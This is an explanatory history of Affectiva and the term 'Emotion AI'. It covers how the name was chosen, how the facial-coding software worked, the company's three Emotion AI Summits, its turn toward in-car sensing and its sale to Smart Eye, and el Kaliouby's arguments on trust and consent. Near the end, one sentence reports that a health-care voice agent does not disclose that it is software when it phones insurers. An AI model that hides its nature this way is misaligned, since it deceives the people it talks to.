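# Rana el Kaliouby's Emotion AI Summit and the spread of the term "Emotion AI"

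## What "Emotion AI" means and how Affectiva chose the name

Emotion AI is a name for software that estimates people's emotional and cognitive states from signals such as the face and voice. Affectiva, a Boston company, adopted the name in 2016 as short for "artificial emotional intelligence" and promoted it from 2017 to 2019 at a yearly conference, the Emotion AI Summit. The technology predates the name and grew out of affective computing, the academic field that studies machines that sense, respond to or simulate emotion. Affectiva's version goes back to research by its co-founder Rana el Kaliouby, an Egyptian-American computer scientist.

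### From a doctorate to a company

El Kaliouby earned her doctorate at Cambridge with a program that guessed a person's state of mind from video of the head and face. In *Mind-reading machines*, El Kaliouby (2005) used a probabilistic model to infer this hidden state from visible signs such as a nod or raised eyebrow. She tested six states beyond "basic" emotions such as joy and anger: agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking and unsure. She reported that the program did about as well as people do. But she tested it on videos of actors from a DVD and of volunteers acting at a conference, and left naturally occurring states for future work.

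She then moved to the MIT Media Lab, where the work was meant to help autistic people. *Affective Computing and Autism*, a 2006 paper, explains that many autistic people have trouble reading non-verbal cues or judging whether a listener is interested. El Kaliouby and her colleagues built aids for them, including emotion-reading glasses they called an "emotional hearing aid".

Her senior colleague there was Rosalind Picard, who had founded affective computing a decade earlier. Picard was an engineer working on image retrieval when she became convinced that intelligent machines would need some understanding of emotion. In *Affective Computing*, a memoir of the field's early years, she recalls that a journal rejected her first manifesto and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She renamed her research group "Affective Computing" in August 1995 and published a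 book under that title in 1997. She defined the field broadly to include computing that "relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion".

By 2009 the Media Lab was receiving so many requests for commercial applications that el Kaliouby was encouraged to start a company, according to *The Emotional Face of Machine Learning* (Klein, 2017). She and Picard founded Affectiva that year and brought in experienced business people to run it. El Kaliouby told IEEE Pulse, a biomedical engineering magazine, that the company had two chief executives before her. In *How to Emotion-Enable Your App* (el Kaliouby, 2015), published that December, she still gave her title as chief strategy and science officer. She became chief executive in May 2016. Picard had left her posts as chairman and chief scientist about three years earlier, according to the company profile hosted by the Swiss university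 EPFL.

### How the software worked

Suppose a viewer agrees to turn on a webcam and smiles at an advertisement. *AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016), a paper by Affectiva staff, explains what the company's software did with each frame of such a video.

The software first finds the face and draws a box around it. Inside the box, it locates 34 landmarks, points that mark features such as the eyes and mouth. If its confidence in the landmarks falls below a threshold, it ignores that face.

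Next the program turns the picture into numbers. *Facial Action Unit Detection using Active Learning and an Efficient Non-Linear Kernel* (Senechal, McDuff and el Kaliouby, 2015) describes how an earlier version did this. That version rotates the face until the eyes are level, scales it to 96 by 96 pixels and divides it into 25 overlapping blocks. For each block it records which way the edges between light and dark run. The result is a list of 2,400 numbers, which changes when a person smiles because the edges around the mouth run in different directions.

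A classifier, a program that has learned from examples to tell two kinds of thing apart, then uses the list to score each facial movement from 0 (absent) to 100 (present). The smiling viewer might score high on "lip corner pull" and near zero on "brow furrow".

The last step combines the movement scores into scores for seven emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt. Affectiva based this step on EMFACS, a scheme by the psychologists Wallace Friesen and Paul Ekman that links combinations of movements to emotions. The raised lip corners increase the score for "joy", which is the label the advertiser sees.

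Affectiva employed coders to label the classifier's examples. They were trained in the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue of visible facial movements that Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. For the 2015 classifiers, at least three coders labelled each video. A frame counted as a smile if at least half the coders marked one, and as a non-smile only if all of them agreed that there was none. Senechal and colleagues discarded all other frames from both training and testing, so their accuracy figures exclude the faces that the coders found hardest to label. The coders also agreed less about smiles (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about raised outer eyebrows (0.89).

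Everything up to the movement score is measurement, though imperfect, because a second person can look at the frame and check whether the lip corners are up. "Joy" is an inference that the frame alone can't confirm, since people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment. Affectiva's *The Emotion Behind Facial Expressions* (2016) explains that FACS records what happens on a face without assigning a meaning to it, and the company thought it important to "decouple" the description of an expression from its interpretation. A puppet feels nothing, but Jay Turcot, Affectiva's director of applied AI, said that with a full set of FACS codes one could in theory make a puppet pull exactly the same face.

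The company's accuracy figures cover facial movements but not emotions such as joy or anger. Affectiva's *Emotion AI 101* (2017) gives a score of over 0.9 for smiles, brow furrows and several other movements, and over 0.8 for subtler ones. The score is the chance that a frame with the movement is rated higher than a frame without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Psychologists still disagree about how often emotions can be correctly inferred from facial movements.

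Affectiva's main selling point was the amount of data behind its software. At the end of 2016 the company said it had more than 4.8 million face videos from 75 countries. In an interview with IEEE Pulse, el Kaliouby cited 56 billion "emotion data points", which she calculated by multiplying 4,879,005 videos by an average of 37.78 seconds, 14 frames a second and 22 scores a frame. Those data points are therefore the software's own output. As of September 2016, people had labelled a little over 60,000 of the more than four million videos by hand, or about 1.5 percent.

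These totals all come from Affectiva, and they are not quite consistent. The figures in IEEE Pulse imply about 51,000 hours of video, but in June 2017 el Kaliouby told the technology publisher O'Reilly that the company had 5.3 million videos totaling only 38,944 hours. The company may have changed how it counted. Either way, the collection was far larger than academic datasets of the time, which had a few thousand videos at most.

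### Naming the category

El Kaliouby (2016) explained where the name came from in *Emotion Technology Year in Review*, posted on Affectiva's blog on December 29. In 2010 she had met Todd Dagres, an investor at Spark Capital, who told her that the best companies "define a new category, name it, seed it and lead it". Marketers call it category creation when a company names a new kind of product and tries to become known as its leader.

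Affectiva had its product for six years before calling it "Emotion AI". MIT News described it as emotion-tracking software in 2014, and el Kaliouby was writing "emotion technology" at the end of 2015. McDuff and colleagues called theirs an "expression recognition toolkit", which is probably the most accurate label anyone at the company gave it.

In 2016, el Kaliouby met with Gabi Zijderveld, the head of marketing, to choose a name. Their leading candidates were emotion recognition, emotion analytics and emotion sensing. El Kaliouby felt that all three were "true to the category" but did not convey how much the technology would change. The two came up with "Emotion AI" and used #EmotionAI in a tweet the same day.

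Affectiva turned down three names that described what the software did and picked one that tied it to artificial intelligence. The timing made commercial sense. In the same post, el Kaliouby noted that AI had gone mainstream that year, that Apple had bought a competitor, Emotient, and that Affectiva had raised more capital and placed itself "at the center of artificial intelligence". An interviewer for MIT Technology Review pointed out to Zijderveld that the company's name is a play on "affective computing", but that term is not on el Kaliouby's list of candidates.

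Accounts differ slightly on who deserves the credit. El Kaliouby described a joint brainstorm, while Affectiva's *Executive Spotlight* (2018) says Zijderveld created the category herself.

The rejected names remained in some use. Less than a year after el Kaliouby's post, Affectiva told developers that Emotion AI was "also known as emotion recognition or emotion detection technology". The Swedish company Smart Eye, which bought Affectiva in 2021, still used the 2016 name in the title of a trade-show leaflet, *Welcome to the World of Affectiva Emotion AI* (2024). Smart Eye (2025) then described Affectiva as a pioneer of "emotion sensing AI", adding "AI" to one of the three rejected names.

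### What the name covers

El Kaliouby gave her most complete short definition of Emotion AI to O'Reilly in 2017. She said machines should "sense and adapt to emotions" much as people do, and that they might do this through facial expressions, gestures, speech or physiology.

That makes "Emotion AI" narrower than affective computing. Picard's field also includes machines that display emotion, or that use something like emotion in their own decision-making, whether or not they measure anyone's face. El Kaliouby's definition is wider than emotion recognition, which only assigns a label or a score to a person from measured signals, because it also has the device act on the result. In practice, the company and its partners used the two terms interchangeably. When iMotions, a firm that sells Affectiva's software to research labs, reissued the 2017 explainer as *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*,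 it replaced "Emotion AI" with "emotion recognition" and left the technical explanation almost unchanged.

El Kaliouby was keenest to distinguish Emotion AI from sentiment analysis of text, which judges from the words alone whether, say, a tweet is positive or negative. She told O'Reilly that words carry only 7 to 10 percent of a message's emotional meaning, against 35 to 40 percent for tone of voice and 50 to 60 percent for face and gesture. She credited the figures to social scientists without naming any, and such exact shares can hardly hold for every kind of message. But the distinction doesn't depend on the figures, since it is based on which signal the software analyses.

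Affectiva's own example of a car that detects a drowsy driver fits the definition less easily. "Eyes closed" is one of the facial movements that McDuff and colleagues' software scored, so a simple alarm could time how long the eyes stay shut and sound a buzzer without the emotion step. Drowsiness is also not one of the seven emotions. The alarm counts as Emotion AI only because Affectiva stretched the term to cognitive states. Affectiva now stretches it further, to "activities, interactions and objects people use", which would also cover a camera that detects a phone in the driver's hand. Used this broadly, the term describes a product line and has little to do with emotion.

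A chatbot that produces sympathetic phrases without estimating how the user feels is simulating emotion, which is affective computing but not Emotion AI in Affectiva's sense. One that guesses the user's mood from typed words is closer to sentiment analysis. A voice assistant that detects strain in someone's speech and changes its manner would fully meet el Kaliouby's definition. Scholars often draw the boundary differently. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, include technologies that "perform, recognise, or record affective states", which covers the sympathetic chatbot because it performs an affective state.

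Affectiva's own core business is the hardest to fit under the "sense and adapt" definition. The company started in ad testing, where its software scores viewers' faces and the advertiser gets the results. The advertiser may re-edit the ad, but no device adapts to anyone, so the definition, read strictly, excludes ad testing. *Nevermind*, a psychological thriller game that used Affectiva's software to change play according to the player's emotional state, fits far better. In practice, then, Emotion AI means software that estimates emotional and cognitive states from signals such as face and voice, whether or not it adapts to them.

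### Did Affectiva coin the term?

Affectiva did not literally coin the term "Emotion AI". Ian Wilson, a developer with a degree in artificial intelligence, was using it ten years before the company did. Wilson (1999), in *The Artificial Emotion Engine, Driving Emotional Behavior*, had presented software that gave game characters emotional states, gestures and facial expressions. In September 2006 he introduced himself on the mailing list of a web-standards group on emotion and listed a venture called "Emotion AI", for "emotional behavior and gesture generation" (Wilson, 2006). He was still using the name in *Dynamic emotion and personality synthesis* (Wilson, 2009), which presented "Emotion AI" technology for lifelike digital characters.

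Wilson, however, used the term for software that gave artificial faces emotional expressions, whereas Affectiva's software read emotions from human faces. Nothing in el Kaliouby's account suggests that she or Zijderveld had heard of him, and two people could easily come up with such a short phrase independently. El Kaliouby and Zijderveld can fairly claim the use of "Emotion AI" as a label for software that reads people's emotional states.

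"Artificial emotional intelligence" builds on the older term "emotional intelligence", which the psychologist Michael Beldoch used in 1964 and Daniel Goleman's book of that name made famous in the 1990s. Picard remembers that the older term sounded like an oxymoron at the time. El Kaliouby had come close to the longer phrase in 2005, when she called her dissertation a step towards "socially and emotionally intelligent machines". Academics commonly use the similar term "emotional AI". The Emotional AI Lab's *Report on Emotional AI, Japan & UK* (2019) used it to cover "affect, states, intention and empathy" as well as emotions.

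Affectiva now says it "created and defined the new technology category of Emotion AI". This is defensible as a claim about the name but not about the technology, because Emotient was selling to the same market before the name existed, and the research field had started its own journal in 2010. Picard has the strongest claim to founding that field, but she credits the inventor Manfred Clynes with an earlier machine for measuring emotion and adds that nobody knows who built the first. White and Katsuno discuss affective computing alongside kansei engineering, a Japanese tradition that began in the 1980s.

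Affectiva's strongest claim is to have popularized the label. By el Kaliouby's count, the company appeared at 70 events in 2016 and in 60 press articles. She wrote that people had already used the term thousands of times, and that an investor had phoned to say his firm wanted to put money into "the Emotion AI space". These figures come from the company's own post, which was meant to promote the name. Outside writers were slower to treat the term as ordinary vocabulary. In 2018, Rivera's *Profile*, a short piece for the American broadcaster PBS, still introduced the technology as artificial emotional intelligence, "or what she [el Kaliouby] calls 'Emotion AI.'"

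## The three summits and the spread of the name

Affectiva was using the term "Emotion AI" by the end of 2016, but it would remain a brand rather than a category unless rival firms, investors and reporters used it too. The company's most visible attempt to spread the term was its yearly Emotion AI Summit.

### What happened at each summit

The first summit took place on 13 September 2017 at the MIT Media Lab in Cambridge. It covered business uses of the technology, and tickets cost $295, according to The Boston Calendar's *Affectiva's Emotion AI Summit*. Speakers included Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's founder; Cynthia Breazeal, founder of the social-robot company Jibo; and staff from Google, NVIDIA and Amazon's Alexa team. Stratabeat, a marketing firm that sponsored the event, also listed Rosalind Picard as a speaker. Affectiva counted 29 speakers and about 325 attendees in its recap,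 *Reflections* (2017). There were more than 20 demonstrations and a "robot petting zoo". At the summit, Affectiva launched an online service that estimates emotion from speech. The company reported coverage by TechCrunch and NPR, among others.

The second summit, on 6 September 2018, moved to the State Room, an events venue in downtown Boston. Affectiva (2018) gave it the theme "Trust in AI". Speakers included Karl Iagnemma, co-founder of the self-driving car company nuTonomy; Peter Weinstock, who ran the simulator program at Boston Children's Hospital; and someone from HireVue, which sold software for video job interviews.

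The attendance figures for that day differ. El Kaliouby reported 43 speakers and 250 attendees in a column for Inc., which Low (2018) reposted as *How To Meet the Growing Need For Trust*. The company's caption for its highlight video, copied in *Affectiva Emotion AI Summit Highlight 2017*, lists more than 40 speakers and 300 attendees. By either figure, the audience was somewhat smaller than in 2017, but there were about 50% more speakers.

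The third summit was on 15 October 2019, again at the State Room, and its theme was "human-centric AI". Tickets had gone up to $325, according to The Boston Calendar's *Emotion AI Summit 2019*. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist known for his warnings about advanced AI, discussed the technology's effect on humanity with Eric Schurenberg, head of the company that publishes Inc. and Fast Company. Near the end, el Kaliouby talked about the future with a ten-year-old called Adam. The software firm Kanda (2019), which had a booth there, expected more than 300 attendees, so the event was probably about as big as in 2017.

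Affectiva planned a fourth summit for 14 October 2020. On 3 March, *AI in 2020* (2020) invited people to register, and *Emotion AI Summit 2020* asked for talks on "The Next Decade of AI". By 20 March, *Our AI Favorites, to Peruse at Home* (2020) was recommending videos to watch at home and promising virtual events. Affectiva then cancelled the summit because of COVID-19 and announced a new date, 19 October 2021, on its *Emotion AI Summit* page.

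Affectiva agreed to a takeover by Smart Eye less than five months before that date, and the series appears to have ended with the 2019 edition. The pandemic explains why there was no summit in 2020, but the sale is the likelier reason the series didn't come back, since Smart Eye sold driver-monitoring systems and had less need to promote a category called Emotion AI.

### The summit as marketing

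Heuer (2021), in *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology*, called the name "a catchy way to stake a claim" in a field that was filling up with competitors. He reported that el Kaliouby and Picard had at first avoided the word "emotion" because they worried it would be poorly received in a mostly male industry.

Gabi Zijderveld, the marketing chief who had helped choose the name, explained on the marketing podcast Renegade Thinkers Unite (2018) how she promoted it. She wrote about the technology in plain language and built up a circle of "brand ambassadors", technology advocates and press contacts, some of whom got handwritten notes. Besides sales leads, she tracked press coverage, influential people in the industry and the diversity of the audience at live events. The episode also covers how to get more than 40 speakers to an event "for free". If the summit's speakers were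 unpaid, Affectiva got dozens of respected people to appear at an event named after its chosen term, before a paying audience.

Even this podcast's show notes mostly call the technology "emotional AI", including in a line that praises Zijderveld's team for crafting "a narrative around emotional AI". Affectiva reused that line on its own blog three weeks later, with "Emotion AI" in place of "emotional AI". The company added that she had positioned it "to dominate this space".

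In its closing remarks at the first summit, Affectiva asked companies to build Emotion AI into their products, asked developers to download its tools, and told everyone else, as "members of this ecosystem", to "stay engaged" in "this Emotion AI movement". The word "movement" overstated what was mostly a list of prospective partners, customers and newsletter readers. The recap put a "Tweet this" link after nearly every quotation from a speaker.

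The 2019 speakers show who belonged to this ecosystem. Qwoted, a service that puts reporters in touch with experts, listed 40 of them with their employers:

| Group | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Carmakers, their suppliers and others in the car business | 10 |
| Other companies | 9 |
| Affectiva staff | 7 |
| Journalists and media executives | 5 |
| Investors and bankers | 3 |
| Professors | 3 |
| Others (a nonprofit, an MIT startup program, an artist) | 3 |

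The count is rough, because the published program includes a few people who are missing from the list, and job titles don't show who was a paying customer. But at least three of the outside employers had a clear commercial tie to the host, Affectiva. The car-parts maker Aptiv had invested in the company, iMotions sold Affectiva's software, and both were sponsors, as was meQuilibrium, which works on employee stress. One of the professors, Peter Robinson of Cambridge, had supervised el Kaliouby's doctorate. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at nearby Northeastern University and one of the field's best-known critics, was not on the list.

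Graham Page spoke at all three summits. At the second he represented Kantar Millward Brown, a market research firm that used Affectiva's software, and at the third he was Affectiva's managing director of media analytics.

All of this is normal for a company conference, and Affectiva did not control some of the speakers. The five media guests are the most interesting group in terms of category creation. They gave the day some independence by chairing panels and interviewing guests, but they also worked for the kind of outlets whose coverage Zijderveld was measuring.

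### From emotions to cars

In *Emotion AI Summit 2017*, Affectiva said the technology would transform eight fields, including cars, education, gaming and retail. The company launched a product for cars in March 2018, and the summit's program changed quickly after that.

The main exhibit at the second summit was a bright pink car called the Mobile Lab. A camera in the cabin monitored the person in the driver's seat for two alerts, neither of which needed an emotion score. If the software classified that person as drowsy, a tablet on the center console suggested a nearby coffee shop, a rest stop, favorite music or the air conditioning. If the driver looked away for too long, the tablet recommended looking back at the road.

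Regina Savage, a managing director at Morgan Stanley, introduced the 2018 car panel by describing the industry's problem with "Level 3" automation, according to Affectiva's *Building Trust in Next Generation Vehicles* (2018). A Level 3 car drives itself, but the driver can still take back control. Savage warned that people might trust such a car too much and stop paying attention, leaving them unable to react when they had to take over. A camera that can tell whether the driver is awake and watching the road addresses part of this problem, so carmakers had a practical reason to buy one whatever they thought of emotion recognition.

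By the third summit, five of the eight workshops and four of the 17 main-stage items were about vehicles, according to Affectiva's *Emotion AI Summit 2019*. One main-stage talk was on the "In-Cabin Sensing Market". In-cabin sensing is the car industry's name for systems that track the people inside a vehicle. *Trust is a Two-Way Street* (2018) announced a workshop for that year's summit by Lex Fridman, then a research scientist at MIT, on estimating a person's mental workload from video of the face. The 2019 program listed a workshop with the same title by an engineer from BMW.

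Advertising had nearly disappeared from the main stage, where only Page gave a talk about brands. Yet that April, el Kaliouby had called ad testing a profitable business, as reported in Xconomy's *Affectiva Raises $26M to Get Self-Driving Cars to Know Your Mood*. The summit instead promoted the market that Affectiva hoped to win.

### Who else used the name

MIT Sloan's *Emotion AI, explained*, by Meredith Somers, is the clearest sign that the term had spread beyond Affectiva. New Savanna's *Emotion final frontier of AI* (2019) dates the article to 8 March 2019. Somers defined emotion AI as a branch of artificial intelligence that "measures, understands, simulates, and reacts to human emotions", and gave "affective computing" as another name for it. Besides Affectiva, her examples included Cogito, whose software helps call center workers judge a caller's mood, and a Media Lab wearable that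 releases a scent when its wearer is stressed.

As the name spread, el Kaliouby lost control over its meaning. Somers wrote it in lower case and applied it to a whole research field, including machines that simulate emotion, which el Kaliouby's definition had left out. Wikipedia redirects "Emotion AI" to its article on affective computing, and IEEE Pulse has also treated the two as one field. Its writer quoted Picard as saying, "I try to be very careful with my language."

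Companies other than Affectiva were also using the name. The Russian firm Neurodata Lab ran a workshop called "Social & Emotion AI for Industry" at the main academic conference on affective computing in September 2019, according to Emotional AI's *International Conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction* (2019). The vendor Entropik sells its own "Emotion AI" to brands, according to its *Emotion AI* (2025). Harvard Chan School's *Skyler Place*, a biography of a former Cogito executive, describes Cogito as "a Boston-based emotion AI company".

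Grimes (2020) announced a rival event, the "Emotion AI Conference", held online in May 2020 with Daniel McDuff, a former Affectiva scientist, as keynote speaker. Grimes invited people who worked on voice and faces, and also people who analyzed text, which el Kaliouby's definition excluded.

It is harder to judge whether investors recognized Emotion AI as a category. The research firm CB Insights put Affectiva on its 2020 list of the 100 leading AI startups, which covered AI companies of every kind. Affectiva wrote that this "validates the Emotion AI category that we have created and defined", but its place on the list is evidence only that CB Insights thought highly of the company.

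Usage never settled completely. In February 2019, MIT Technology Review's *When our devices can read our emotions* introduced an interview with Zijderveld herself by referring to the "emerging field of 'emotion-tracking AI'". The same magazine later made a two-part podcast series on "emotion AI", which began with Strong and Hao's *What's Behind a Smile*. When Affectiva was sold in 2021, TechTarget's *Affectiva emotion AI vendor latest in AI acquisition wave* used the term in its headline as if every reader would know it, while Korosec's *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M* did not use it.

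### How much credit the summits deserve

The name "Emotion AI" was in circulation before the first summit. When Zijderveld joined Affectiva in September 2014, the company called itself a leader in "emotion analytics" in a press release (Affectiva, 2014). By 2016, her biography for a conference, Sched's *Gabi Zijderveld*, described the company as "the leader in Emotion AI". When Affectiva (2017) announced the first summit, it boasted that Fortune, Fast Company, TechCrunch and CNET had covered the subject.

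Later uses of the term that can be traced to Affectiva usually came through el Kaliouby herself. Somers quoted her in the MIT Sloan article. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Empathy to Work* (Moore, 2018) called Affectiva an "emotion AI company" in Fortune 18 days after the second summit, but the occasion for the article was el Kaliouby's talk at Fortune's own conference in Chicago. She had been giving similar talks and interviews since before the summits began. Some later users may also have arrived at the phrase on their own, since companies in those years were commonly adding "AI" to names.

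The summits probably helped Affectiva's business more than they spread the term "Emotion AI". They brought press coverage for the speech product and brought el Kaliouby together with people from the car industry. Iagnemma, whose company had been bought by Aptiv, spoke at the September 2018 summit. Seven months later Aptiv led a $26 million investment in Affectiva, and it then sponsored the 2019 summit and sent a speaker. The two companies may well have been talking before the 2018 summit, so the order of events is at most weak evidence that the summit led to the investment.

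### "Human Perception AI" and the sale

Affectiva began to move away from its own term while the summits were still running. When it announced Aptiv's investment in April 2019, it called itself the leader in Emotion AI and the pioneer of "Human Perception AI", which it defined as "software that can understand all things human". In the press release, which 5G Technology World reprinted as *Affectiva Raises $26 Million to Fast Track Human Perception AI*, el Kaliouby said the technology had "evolved to detect more than just emotions". The Aptiv executive David Paja used only the new name in his statement.

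Less than three years after choosing "Emotion AI", Affectiva was trying to create a second category, "Human Perception AI". The new name fitted the car business better, but "all things human" was a much bigger claim than the software could support, and carmakers already had the plain term "in-cabin sensing". By October 2019, Affectiva was selling Human Perception AI at its Emotion AI Summit, whose theme was human-centric AI.

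On 25 May 2021, Smart Eye (2021) announced that it would buy Affectiva for $73.5 million. Korosec reported that about $6 million of this was in cash and the rest in new Smart Eye shares, some of them due up to two years later. The price was about 1.4 times the $53 million that investors had put into Affectiva by April 2019. This was a modest return for a company that said it had created the field and had predicted that it would become a "multi-billion dollar industry".

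When Smart Eye announced that it was buying Affectiva, its chief executive, Martin Krantz, praised Affectiva's "pioneering work in establishing the field of Emotion AI". He had good reason to praise a company he was buying. The headline of the press release was about the "interior sensing market", and Smart Eye already had 84 production contracts with carmakers for systems that track drivers' eyes.

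### From Emotion AI to human-centric AI

El Kaliouby became Smart Eye's deputy chief executive and still had that title when Fridman, by then a popular podcaster, interviewed her about "Emotion AI, Social Robots, and Self-Driving Cars" in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Rana el Kaliouby*. She and Zijderveld later founded Blue Tulip Ventures, which invests in young AI companies. Zijderveld's Tufts University biography, *Gabi Zijderveld*, still credits her with having "created new technology categories".

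El Kaliouby now uses the theme of the last summit, human-centric AI, as her label. "Our thesis is human-centric AI," she told Kirsner (2025) in *Is AI a Bubble… or a Massive Opportunity?*, meaning AI that "amplifies and augments human ability". The phrase "Emotion AI" does not appear in the edited interview. *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby*, her biography for the prize foundation XPRIZE, defines human-centric AI as ethical and "good for people, good for the planet", and introduces Affectiva only as "an MIT spin-out". She used the new label again in an April 2026 interview with Fast Company, which survives in QOSHE's *Rana el Kaliouby on why AI needs a more human future* (2026).

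"Emotion AI" described a kind of software, while "human-centric AI" describes an investor's intentions and can cover companies in health care, education, climate and robotics, all of which are on Blue Tulip's list. It can be hard to tell which companies the term excludes. One of el Kaliouby's examples is Synthpop, a company she invested in before starting Blue Tulip, which makes a voice agent for health care paperwork. She told Kirsner that the agent doesn't disclose that it is software when it phones an insurance company. In a 2026 interview at MIT, broadcast as the Pioneers of AI episode *ChatGPT doesn’t want you to email your ex*, she said that customers of such a company might need fewer human administrators, though human oversight would remain.

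However, she has kept the idea behind the older name. In the same interview she complained that most AI is "completely oblivious" to people's faces and tone of voice, and called understanding them "the next frontier in AI". Affectiva made much the same complaint, under the heading "Technology Devoid of Emotion", when it announced the first summit nine years earlier.

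## The ethics panels and el Kaliouby's case for trust and consent

Every Emotion AI Summit included an ethics panel, and el Kaliouby sat on the first one. In talks and articles between 2015 and 2020, she argued that people could trust software that reads their feelings if companies asked permission, trained it on diverse faces and turned down the wrong customers.

### The three panels

Eric Schurenberg, then editor in chief of Inc., moderated the 2017 panel. El Kaliouby's fellow panelists were John C. Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, and Richard Yonck, a futurist. Affectiva's *The Future of AI* (2017) gives their answers to one question, about an imagined self-driving Tesla in 2020. A girl chases a ball into the road, and the car can either hit her or swerve into oncoming traffic and kill its passenger. Schurenberg asked what the car should do and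 who should decide.

Nobody answered him directly. El Kaliouby doubted that countries with "conflicting agendas" would agree on one set of rules, and asked whether the car should save the most people or protect its occupant. Yonck said that attitudes differ between cultures and that even the same person might react differently in identical circumstances, so a human driver is not an obvious standard.

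Havens came closest to a proposal when he borrowed Jason Millar's idea of a "moral proxy", a record of the rider's values that the car would follow, much as a hospital follows a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion. The comparison is weak because a patient who refuses blood risks only their own life, while a rider who chooses to survive causes the girl's death. Havens said that many people promise to spare her but admit, when pressed, that they would rather live.

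The dilemma had little to do with Affectiva's product. The car has to detect where the girl and the oncoming traffic are, but people's moods don't affect what it should do. The panel discussed other ethical problems, but Affectiva's post covers only this one.

The 2018 panel, "Ethics in AI: Addressing Diversity, Inclusion and Bias", was much closer to what Affectiva sold. Aaron Pressman of Fortune moderated it and described it a week later in the magazine's newsletter, *Data Sheet—How to Fight the Growing Scourge of Algorithmic Bias in AI* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2018). The panelists were Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture; and Mark Latonero of the Data & Society Research Institute.

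As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini worked on an art project that projected images onto people's faces. The project's software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. She then tested three well-known commercial programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, and all three did worse on darker-skinned faces, particularly women's. The programs' task was to classify each face by gender, as a chart in Buolamwini's (2019) testimony to Congress shows, although Pressman wrote that they had trouble "identifying" the darker-skinned faces. Her results therefore do not measure emotion software directly, but they gave every company that analyzes faces good reason to check its own software.

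Buolamwini suggested three remedies: more diverse teams of programmers ("who codes matters"), more diverse training data, and closer attention to the laws and practices around the uses of AI. Chowdhury supported the call for diverse teams with an example that el Kaliouby repeated in the Inc. column Low reposted: iPhones often die outdoors in Nordic winters, so people there carry chargers, but Apple's designers in California rarely have that problem, and people solve the problems they know. Neither Pressman nor el Kaliouby attributed a particular remark to Latonero.

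Affectiva's *Emotion AI Summit 2019 Spotlight* (2019) announced a panel called "How Do We Realize Ethical AI?", with Will Knight of WIRED as moderator. The planned panelists were Terah Lyons, head of the Partnership on AI; Heather Patterson, a researcher at Intel Labs; and Deena Shakir, a partner at the investment firm Lux Capital. Affectiva's list of recordings from the day names only Knight and Lyons. Lyons also appears in Affectiva's podcast with summit speakers. But the list gives just one panelist for every panel, so it is almost certainly incomplete, and Patterson and Shakir may well have taken part.

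No account of their discussion seems to have been published. In an interview for the announcement, Lyons predicted that more and more people would let companies collect "fairly intimate data" about them. She hoped companies would come to consider ethics routinely when developing products. She had a connection to Affectiva, which belonged to the Partnership on AI alongside Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

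Peter Robinson, el Kaliouby's former supervisor at Cambridge, gave a separate talk that day, and the text of his slides survives as *Academia and ethical AI* (Robinson, 2019). He showed video from a camera on the dashboard of el Kaliouby's car in Cairo. The software's main inference was "uncertain" when the driver was lost and "comfort" when the driver was talking on a mobile phone. The second inference may be correct, but it shows how little an emotion label can reveal about danger.

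Robinson then listed his concerns: the power of information, individual privacy, and the effects on employment and job satisfaction. He urged researchers to distinguish between "intended effects and actual outcomes", and discussed the codes of conduct of professional societies, which put the public interest first among a computer scientist's duties. These codes can bind an engineer but offer little guidance on which products a company should sell.

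### The "new social contract"

El Kaliouby's Inc. column after the 2018 summit set out a "new social contract" between people and AI. It had five tenets:

- Trust must be reciprocal, so AI has to trust people as well.
- AI needs emotional intelligence.
- Diverse teams must build it.
- Companies must train it on diverse data.
- It must be ethical.

The idea of AI trusting people is the strangest of these. Her example was the semi-autonomous car, which has to detect whether its driver is alert. That requirement is sensible, but "trust" is an odd word for it, because checking up on someone is what people do when they don't trust them.

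A contract also needs parties who can keep or break it, which the company collecting the data can do and the software cannot. El Kaliouby came close to saying this when she wrote that products are "only as ethical and trustworthy as the company building them". She said the summit's speakers had helped to "set the rules", but most of them came from companies, and no one represented the people whose faces the software would read.

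Her example for the ethics tenet was Amazon, which had done well in a ranking of brands by Affectiva's customer Kantar. Amazon was a poor choice in 2018. In July, *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?* (O'Brien, 2018) had reported that the company was resisting pressure from its employees and privacy advocates to halt Rekognition, the face-recognition tool it sold to police.

El Kaliouby didn't mention consent in the column. She added it in a 2019 World Economic Forum article, *How do we build trust between humans and AI?*, where she wrote of "considering the need for opt-in and consent". In RE•WORK's *Interview with Rana el Kaliouby, CEO, Affectiva*, the contract had four tenets, which included respect for data but no longer included emotional intelligence.

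### Neutral technology and refused customers

El Kaliouby's wider argument begins with the claim that technology is neutral. Moore reported that el Kaliouby made this claim in a 2018 talk in Chicago, saying that the software that helps a psychiatrist can also help a secret police force, so people have to choose the good uses. Gabi Zijderveld similarly told MIT Technology Review that terrorists use trucks and Google Maps too.

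The political philosopher Danielle Allen challenged her on this at a public discussion in Boston. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is technology evil?*, Allen said that every technology is designed to solve a problem, and that because somebody chose the problem and what to optimize, the result "is never neutral".

El Kaliouby replied that the original purpose is often benign. Hers had been to help autistic children read faces. Affectiva then released a kit for developers, found that people were using it "in all sorts of different ways", and rewrote its terms to require opt-in consent.

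Allen has the stronger argument here. The reply cites a benign purpose, which is still a purpose and so supports her point. Affectiva's later choices were not neutral either. For ad testing, it designed a system that watches viewers "unobtrusively", in Zijderveld's word, and reports to the advertiser. But el Kaliouby's case doesn't depend on technology being neutral. If designers build purposes into their products, a company has even more reason to be careful about what it makes and who buys it. She said much the same later in the discussion, "You can't get away by saying you're just the technologist."

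El Kaliouby's best evidence that Affectiva was careful is an investment it turned down. Harvard Business School's *Why AI can't afford to discount diversity* reports her account of rejecting $40 million from a security agency in 2011. She asked herself whether she wanted to spend her and her team's attention on a problem where "we're not building trust and respecting users". The sum would have been very large for a two-year-old company, given that Affectiva had raised only $53 million in total by April 2019.

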